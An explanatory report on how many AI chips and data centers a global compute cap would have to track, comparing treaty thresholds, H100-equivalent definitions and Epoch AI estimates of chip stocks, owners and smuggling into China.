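# How many AI chips and data centers a global compute cap would have to track

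## What would a global compute cap have to count?

A global compute cap is an international rule that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, or may hold without outside supervision. No such rule exists yet, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that ever larger training runs will produce AI systems nobody can control. The drafts rely on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors running for months. These processors are expensive, come from very few manufacturers and, unlike software, can't be copied for free.

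Most of the drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous one would already exist, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose governance team wrote one of the drafts. A government can measure computing power in advance. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things an inspector could examine.

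*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates enforcement into two jobs. One is to check that declared computing does what its owner says it does, and the other is to make sure that nobody runs undeclared computing, whether in a known data center, in a hidden one, or across scattered chips. The first job needs a list of sites and their chips. The second also needs a worldwide chip total to compare with that list, because a hidden cluster may show up only as chips that left a factory but aren't on the list.

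### From chip to data center

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, but Google (which makes the TPU), Amazon, AMD and Huawei also have their own. Engineers mount several chips, often eight, in a server, stack servers in racks, and connect the racks with fast network links to form a cluster, so that all the chips can work on one job. The building or campus that houses the chips is a facility, and a large facility is an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts.

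The MIRI draft, set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), says that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It therefore covers any set of chips that could be configured for AI work and is fast enough. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, likewise covers only dedicated AI chips from the five designers above. The published counts may thus be somewhat lower than the number of chips a treaty based on speed would cover.

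These proposals rely mainly on two units with nearly the same name. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer has performed, and FLOP/s is the number it performs each second. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. A training cap limits the total FLOP that go into one model. A hardware threshold is a level of FLOP/s, in one place or network, above which the owner must be monitored or have a licence. The notation varies between sources. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write FLOPS for the rate, while Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, uses "FLOPs" for both. "Compute" also has two meanings. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses it for both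 the hardware and the amount of calculation.

The total also needs a rule for what to include. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the total by switching to shorter numbers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a broader count that includes all the computation in a model's causal history, such as data preparation and fine-tuning. If a small model learned from a larger one's output, the larger one's training counts too. Discarded trial models don't count, provided a human decided to drop them.

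### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Analysts use two definitions of H100e.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. It rates the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). This is the "dense" rating, which excludes a mode that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Scher and colleagues instead define the unit as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, the 16-bit format. Both figures describe the same chip, since chips typically perform half as many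 operations per second when the numbers are twice as long.

The two definitions give almost the same answer for most chips, as Epoch AI notes, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed of nearly every design. But a chip that ran at 990 TFLOP/s in both formats would count as one H100e under the draft agreement and half of one in Epoch AI's database. The choice of format also matters when a proposal states its threshold in FLOP/s without naming one. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate and about 50,000 at the 8-bit rate.

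Both versions use a chip's rated specifications. Its real speed also depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a system can hit its memory limit long before it reaches its rated FLOP/s. They still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger for a rule, because finer measures are complicated and vary from system to system. That seems right for a treaty, where the parties need a number they can't argue about. But two sites with the same H100e may differ noticeably in what they can train.

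### Chips, capacity, sites

An enforcer can count physical chips, computing capacity or facilities. The three totals don't move together, and different rules need different ones.

Custody rules require a count of physical chips, regardless of their speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each country to submit a register of the chips in its larger clusters, with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Countries must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction.

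A training cap or a hardware threshold has to count computing capacity, because a few hundred new chips can do the work of a thousand old ones. Replacing each H100 with a TPUv7, for example, more than doubles a site's capacity without changing its chip count. Inspections require a count of facilities, because somebody has to travel to each building, whether it holds 50 chips or 50,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tasks that roughly match these counts. Tracking newly made chips from the factory into monitored facilities requires counting physical chips. Keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules requires counting the facilities and the chips inside each. Finding hidden capacity fits less neatly because it requires estimates of the world stock (well over ten million chips, by their figures), how much of it has a known owner, and roughly how many buildings could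 hold the rest.

### Where four proposals draw the line

Four proposals give numbers. Three have already been introduced, and the fourth is *A Narrow Path* (2025), a treaty plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the plan's thresholds. The last column of the table below converts FLOP/s at the 16-bit rate.

| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Requires approval, a licence or reporting above (FLOP) | Speed threshold (FLOP/s) | In H100e |
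|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^16: monitoring | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | none | 10^20, as an example | about 100,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17: licence; 10^19: ban | about 100; about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18: reporting and extra checks; 10^20: ban | about 1,000; about 100,000 |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the ceiling in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify a ceiling. They mention that figure, and 10^20 FLOP/s, only as examples of what regulatory proposals often cite. A policy brief from ControlAI confirms that the plan by Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP.

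Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s restricts how fast a finished AI system may run, not how much hardware someone may own. For a single model in steady use, however, that speed is roughly the speed of the cluster running it. The 10^18 FLOP/s threshold applies to hardware directly, since a fast-networked cluster of that size would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. Aguirre equates this threshold with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That tenfold difference between the chips holds only if the H100 is rated at 16 bits and the B200 at 4 bits. In the same format, a B200 is worth about two and a half H100s, so the threshold would be nearer 400 B200s. A treaty that didn't specify the number format would invite disputes over how many chips reach the threshold.

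Scher and colleagues would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can already download the weights of many large models and build on them.

Hardware thresholds range from 16 H100e to about 100,000, a factor of more than 6,000. Existing laws are towards the permissive end. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP/s for data centers, as Fenwick describes. Strict proposals date back to at least 2023, when *Taking control* called for a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP.

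That figure is less than the compute used to train models that people already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. When the team chose the figure, they knew that nobody can say how much computation a dangerous system needs, and they expected that better algorithms would produce more capable models from the same FLOP by the time a treaty took effect.

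### How a training cap becomes a hardware threshold

Nobody can see FLOP from outside a building. What an inspector can find is hardware, so a cap on total operations has to turn into a rule about how much hardware may go unwatched. The link is a short formula:

time to reach the cap = cap ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% is a reasonable working figure.

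Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at the 16-bit rate have a combined peak of 16 × 990 TFLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and deliver about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. They would take a hundred times as long, about five years, to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

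Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. They assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Different assumptions can change the estimate from five years to two, so a cautious enforcer would plan around the shorter time.

Given the time to break the cap that an enforcer will tolerate, the formula also gives the number of chips that may stay unwatched. At the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation, breaking a 10^24 cap within one year takes about 80 H100s. A 10^25 cap takes about 800 and a 10^27 cap about 80,000. A cap ten times lower can be broken in the same time by a cluster a tenth the size, and there are many more small clusters to find than large ones.

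The same division shows how much slack the other proposals build in. A cluster just under Miotti and colleagues' licensing line of 100 H100e would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which training needs a licence. A cluster just under Aguirre's line of 1,000 H100e would reach 10^25 FLOP in nine or ten months, and the outright ban at 10^27 FLOP in about 80 years.

Those long times hold only if each cluster works alone. Ten sets of 16 H100s, training one model together, would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of five years. Slow connections between sites used to make that impractical. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, at comparable performance. This is a good reason to set a hardware threshold well below the one calculated for a single cluster.

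### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft tries to close that gap by defining a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100e. The chips must also be in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between their servers, or work on the same jobs over a network. Every covered cluster must be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to monitoring.

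Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and the bandwidth figure is higher than an internet connection outside a data center provides. The rule would therefore not affect hobbyists, but it could easily cover businesses and universities. A building with two eight-chip H100 servers has exactly 16 chips and falls outside the definition, but adding a third server would bring it in.

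Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips of the generation after the H100. It would exceed the threshold more than four times over even if each chip were no faster than an H100, and on Nvidia's specifications the rack comes to roughly 180 H100e. Eight TPUv7s, at 2.3 H100e each, also exceed the threshold. A threshold that meant two full servers in 2023 can now be reached by a single rack, or even part of one, and reaching it will take less and less equipment as chips improve.

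Under this definition, chips in the same place belong to the same set, so a campus with 100,000 chips counts as one covered cluster, and so does a university basement with three servers. The number of covered clusters is therefore close to the number of separate sites with more than 16 H100e. Most of these sites will probably be small, even though large ones hold most of the capacity.

Smaller sets of chips may stay outside declared facilities, as long as their owners don't link them up, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would have to make only "reasonable efforts" to detect sales that together create a new cluster. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to drop further, perhaps to 8 H100e, but MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

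## How many AI chips are there?

Chip designers had shipped about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* database is probably the most complete public count. This is the newest usable worldwide total. The database was last updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview revised six days earlier, still uses worldwide figures from the fourth quarter of 2025. A lower figure that also circulates, more than 15 million H100e, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, when much of the underlying data ran only to about October 2025.

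The stock is certainly larger now. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Roughly extrapolating, if that pace held through 2026, designers would add 33 million H100e during the year, bringing the stock to about 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. Epoch AI also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and a cruder estimate that multiplies 20 million by 2.6 gives 52 million.

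Sales have grown less smoothly than that curve. Google shipped about a million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about a million in the second quarter of 2026, and two million in the third. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July. If every designer's shipments had stayed flat until mid-year and then doubled, the September total would be 38 million instead of 42 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capacity will grow two- to threefold over 2026, which gives 40 to 60 million. The estimate from sales data is 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The projection for the end of 2026 is about 50 million, which could easily be off by ten million.

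### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish shipment figures for each chip model, so Epoch AI estimates them from the company's reported revenue. Every quarter Nvidia reports its data center division's revenue and how much of it came from "compute" rather than networking equipment. Compute has made up 80 to 85% of the division's revenue in recent years. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

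In the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or about $99 billion without software and cloud. The H20, a slowed-down chip made for the Chinese market, accounted for about 13%, or $13 billion. The first chips of the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and the similar H200, which together make up most of the previous generation, Hopper. At an average price of $28,200, this comes to about 2.7 million chips, almost exactly what the database lists for the calendar year 2024.

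The price is the least certain number in that calculation. The model uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip for 2024, which would mean 3.0 million chips at the low price or 2.3 million at the high one. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and it is often unclear whether a published price is for a bare chip or a share of a complete server. In one breakdown, the price of an eight-chip H100 server was 38% higher than that of its chips alone. Nvidia seems to sell only a minority of its chips in its own servers, so the effect on its average revenue per chip is smaller, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

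Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given something close to an official count. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. The totals differ by only 2%, but the gap in capacity is larger because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. If Huang's numbers are right, Epoch's estimate is almost 0.9 million H100e too low.

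Huang's figures and the revenue model agree more closely on the number of chips than on revenue. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which implies $25,000 per chip, while the model gives about $126 billion and a price closer to $30,000. Rounding, server parts or sales credited to the wrong generation could each explain some of the difference. The chip counts are still similar because the model divides a higher revenue by a higher price.

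Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia had started counting each piece as a GPU. By that method, a rack with 72 packages has 144 GPUs. Any treaty that requires countries to report their chips will have to define a chip as either the package or the piece of silicon. Otherwise, two honest counts of the same rack could differ by a factor of two.

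### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so the chips don't appear as sales in Google's accounts. Epoch AI therefore estimates what Google pays Broadcom. In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and related networking. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and roughly 90% of those went to Google, so Google's estimated payments were about $12 billion.

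TPUs have no public price either. The model adds up the cost of a chip's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm estimates $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips. The estimated split between TPU versions is also uncertain because it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

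AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. The main firm number for AI chips alone is AMD's statement that they earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, the model uses an assumed AI chip share of AMD's data center revenue, such as 25 to 40% in the second quarter. These ranges are wide, but they hardly affect the total because AMD makes up only about 6% of world capacity.

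In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its main AI chip at the time. Epoch scaled up from satellite images of two large campuses by guessing what share of Amazon's fleet they held. It noted in the data that it was relatively confident the true number was above 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. The estimate was almost 1.8 times that figure, even though Trainium2 is used in some of the world's largest and best-documented data centers. The number of older Amazon chips is still uncertain, between 200,000 and 1 million in 2024, though each has only about a fifth of an H100's capacity.

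For Huawei, whose Ascend series is the leading Chinese AI chip, the database uses other analysts' figures, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascends, the broker Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI uses the SemiAnalysis figure because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail than the others. Epoch AI also suggests that the government figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The chips' speed is uncertain too, as published ratings for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. China's Cambricon, a sixth designer added to the database after the original five, sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, a number that comes almost directly from its annual report.

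Epoch AI has said that its estimate for Nvidia is its most certain and its estimate for Amazon its least certain. Since Amazon's announcement, the estimate for Huawei looks weaker than Amazon's. It isn't based on any disclosure from Huawei, and the published figures differ by a factor of four. Having the poorest data on Huawei is awkward for a global cap, because an outside party would want to verify Chinese production most.

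### How wide the error ranges are

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and in most of them the upper end is about twice the lower end. A range that wide for the whole stock would run from roughly 14 to 28 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The total is probably somewhat better known than that, because two-thirds of it is Nvidia's and the estimates for Nvidia are tighter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 541,000 B300s (the later Blackwell chip) in the third quarter of 2025, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000. The range for Google's TPUv7 in the same quarter is 24,000 to 78,000. Epoch's low estimates for Nvidia through October 2025 add up to 9.6 million H100e and its high estimates to 13.4 million, with a central figure of 11.4 million. If Nvidia's total stays within that margin and everyone else's is off by half in the same direction, the world stock is between about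 16 and 26 million H100e.

Errors in different quarters are unlikely to cancel out enough to justify a much narrower range. If the assumed H100 price is too high, it is probably too high in every quarter, which would make every quarter's chip count too low. The Amazon correction also shows that a central estimate can be off by more than the usual margin.

Even the narrower range is ten million H100e wide. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e, the size at which some proposed hardware bans begin, would be 0.5% of the end-2025 stock. Estimates built from revenue and prices cannot reveal a cluster that small, but they can show whether a set of national declarations is plausible and could expose a country that left out a large part of its chips. To notice a single missing cluster, an enforcer would need shipment records from the manufacturers, who know exactly how many chips they sold.

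### From H100e to objects

Epoch AI estimates that there were roughly 20 million physical AI chips in 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Total capacity was 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which some writers misquote as "20.2 million chips". The two numbers happened to be nearly the same at that date.

The number of chips matches the number of H100e because the stock at the end of 2025 contained enough slow chips to offset the fast ones. In Epoch AI's table, a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, AMD's MI300X as 1.3, Google's TPU v6e as 0.93, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67, an A100 (the generation before the H100) as 0.32, the TPU v5e as 0.2 and the H20 as 0.15.

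The table below adds up those figures by designer, using the corrected Amazon estimate and filling in the last quarter of 2025 from Voronoi. It assumes that nearly all of Nvidia's shipments in that quarter were Blackwells.

| Designer | H100e (millions) | Physical chips (millions) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Google | 3.8 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| AMD | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
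| Amazon | 1.0–1.1 | 1.6–2.4 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Total | about 20 | 20–21 | about 1 |

For an inspector, the differences between the table's rows matter more than the total. Google has well under a third of Nvidia's capacity but more than half as many chips. The roughly 1.5 million H20s outnumber all of Huawei's Ascends, but fewer than 90,000 Blackwells would match their combined capacity of 220,000 H100e.

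The gap between the number of chips and their total capacity in H100e is also growing. The 800,000 or so TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had a capacity of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. If the average chip sold in 2026 counts as 2 to 2.5 H100e, the 33 million H100e projected for the year correspond to 13 to 17 million physical chips. The stock at the end of 2026 would then be about 35 million chips with a capacity of just over 50 million H100e. Treating the capacity figure as a chip count would overstate the number of chips inspectors had to track by about half.

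### What the total leaves out

The estimate starts from the sellers' revenue, so it includes chips that smugglers later moved across a border. It still has gaps, some of which make the total too low and others too high.

The database's most obvious gap is chips from other designers. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has Maia, Intel sells Gaudi, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq make more unusual designs. Epoch AI thinks these chips together make up less than 10% of world capacity, but admits that its research on most of them is shallow. Ten percent of the 2025 stock would be about 2 million H100e. The database also leaves out Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, for which the only public figure was an early forecast of about 180,000 units in 2025.

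Gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars are also missing. Close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centers, so the omitted products are a small part of its business. But they are much cheaper per unit, so including them would raise the number of chips proportionally far more than their total value.

The records start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Earlier chips matter little for capacity because growth has been rapid since then, but anyone building a registry would still have to find them. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, and many of those units may still be running.

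On the other hand, Epoch AI's sales total still includes chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. That suits a register that keeps listing broken chips, as the MIRI draft's does, but it complicates the first count under a treaty. If an owner scrapped a thousand A100s in 2025 and kept no record, those chips will appear in the sales total but in nobody's declaration, just as hidden chips would.

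The largest adjustment is for chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker buys the chip, before it reaches a data center. Between 4 and 8 million H100e may therefore have been in factories, warehouses and unfinished data centers, where inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss them.

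### A rival estimate

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates the number of chips from how many the factories could make, given the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging (which joins a chip to its memory) and memory. The estimate covers all designers, with Nvidia at about 60% of the market, and comes to 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 10 million in March 2025.

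An older Epoch AI figure of 4 million H100e seems to contradict this, but it covered only Nvidia's chips. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Compute & Hardware* presents it as the number deployed worldwide in mid-2024. In the current database, Nvidia's shipments since 2022 come to 2.6 million H100e by June 2024, 4.7 million by December and 6.4 million by March 2025. Other designers' chips add about 2.9 million, which makes a world total of about 9.3 million for March 2025 after the Amazon correction. Dean's figure and the older Epoch AI figure differ by 6 million H100e. Other designers' chips account for about 2.9 million of that, and the database's higher Nvidia total for March 2025 accounts for another 2.4 million. The remaining 0.7 million or so is the difference between Dean's figure and the database's total.

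Dean's estimates and the database agree less closely for earlier dates. For the end of 2023, Dean estimates 4 million H100e, while the database total is about 1.6 million. The two nearly agree on Nvidia's shipments during 2023, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. But Dean's market share for Nvidia implies that other chipmakers added 0.8 million that year, while the database has only 0.2 million, all Google's. Dean's total also includes chips from before 2022. These differences shrink relative to the total as the stock grows, which is partly why the totals for 2025 look so close. Dean projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, about 10% below the later estimate from sales.

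The two sources are also not fully independent, because Dean takes the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI's work. But one starts from sales revenue and the other from factory capacity, so a large error in one wouldn't necessarily appear in the other. Epoch AI has since begun comparing the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make the chips it counted with the world's supply of each. Estimating production from the supply side is also valuable to a monitoring body, because a chip designer that hid its sales would still have to buy components.

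Dean also requires a chip to have at least about a quarter of an H100's performance. This excludes the H20 and the TPU v5e, which together make up about 3.9 million of the physical chips in the database, nearly a fifth of the total, but only about 3% of the capacity. The choice of a minimum speed in a treaty could therefore change the number of chips on the inspectors' list by millions while barely changing the computing power under control.

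## Who holds the chips, and how many cannot be traced?

Seven American companies owned about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Chinese companies had acquired about 1.1 million through legal purchases or from Huawei. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller owners, and nobody can identify the holders of perhaps one to two million of those from public data.

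Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the database behind most of these figures. The database divides each chip designer's estimated sales among the buyers, and its most recent complete data are for the fourth quarter of 2025.

### How a chip gets an owner

Custom chips are relatively easy to attribute. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon because it knows of no deliveries to outside buyers before 2026. It assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to China as a whole, without splitting them among companies.

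Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners because Nvidia doesn't publish a customer list and often sells through server makers. But it has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. For most of 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

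Epoch AI corrected some of those shares. The analysts' figures put Meta at 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised the share. It also adjusts for large buyers paying 5 to 10% less per server. If the hyperscalers are half the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar, or 3 to 6% more.

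Epoch AI has physical evidence for two owners, CoreWeave and xAI. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only its power, which reached 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI divided the added megawatts by the power each generation of chip needs. Including chips still waiting for a data center, this gives about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI based its figure for xAI, the AI developer now part of SpaceX, on the estimated capacity of the company's two large sites near Memphis, about 550,000 H100e.

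Most "traced" chips are therefore inferred from a share of some company's revenue, without a serial number or address. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the stock, or 3 million H100e, to specific buildings.

### The account at the end of 2025

| | H100e (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 | 100% |
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% |
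| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| **Traced to these seven companies** | **15.7** | **78%** |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| Other owners | 3.4 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten take the same totals for traced chips, China and other owners from the database, but they write "chips" where the unit is H100e. Epoch AI calculates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total.

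That concentration would help an enforcer, who could reach most of the world's capacity through a handful of companies. It is less useful for identifying who trains which models, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. To check a training run by either company, inspectors would usually have to enter a data center that belongs to another company.

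The table leaves out chips that designers have made but not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. A treaty register that tracks chips from the factory would need to include them.

A tracker can also no longer assume that Google owns every TPU. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom, which planned to deliver about a gigawatt's worth in 2026. Epoch AI puts that at roughly 600,000 chips, which would give Anthropic about 1.4 million H100e.

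### What "other" contains

Most of the 3.4 million H100e in the "other" category are Nvidia chips. Tesla says it has 120,000 of them. Many more belong to dozens of "neoclouds", companies that, like CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips. Most neoclouds are small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 together should hold less than about 0.85 million H100e.

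Nvidia also reports revenue from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own computing capacity outside the United States. Companies usually own these projects, though governments promote them. In 2025 they brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia shipped about 9 million H100e that year, so 15% would be roughly 1.3 million. The category probably overlaps heavily with the neoclouds, but hardly at all with the hyperscalers.

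Subtracting Tesla and the sovereign projects from the "other" category leaves about 1.9 million H100e. Subtracting the 15 neoclouds as well would leave about one million if they were as large as they could be and entirely separate from the sovereign projects. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that "on the order of a million" chips are unaccounted for, but they base this on a judgment that much of the remainder "can likely also be traced" and don't show a subtraction. This rough calculation supports their order of magnitude and suggests that a million is near the low end. It also counts a chip as traced if some sovereign project is known to have bought it, even if an inspector wouldn't know which project.

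The remainder would include chips held by universities, ordinary businesses, government laboratories and cloud companies in the rest of the world, as well as smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia didn't mistakenly credit smuggled chips to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they can only be counted under "other".

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into mainland China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock, and between a third and two-thirds of the one to two million H100e without a publicly known owner. At the top of the range, China would have gained more capacity from smuggling than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

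The estimate combines two others. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or disappeared. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that capacity. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to include undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80%. The result is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

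The other estimate starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and adds about a fifth for chips that don't pass through these sellers. This gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share several cases and both draw on press reports. The combined range is narrower than either original range because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, which makes extreme values rarer. That narrowing is fully justified only if the two models' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A fairer range might be roughly 180,000 to 2.3 million.

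Two earlier estimates are lower. One is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The other is from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the central estimates. Each is a median, so the figures for the two years don't add up exactly to the total.

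| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
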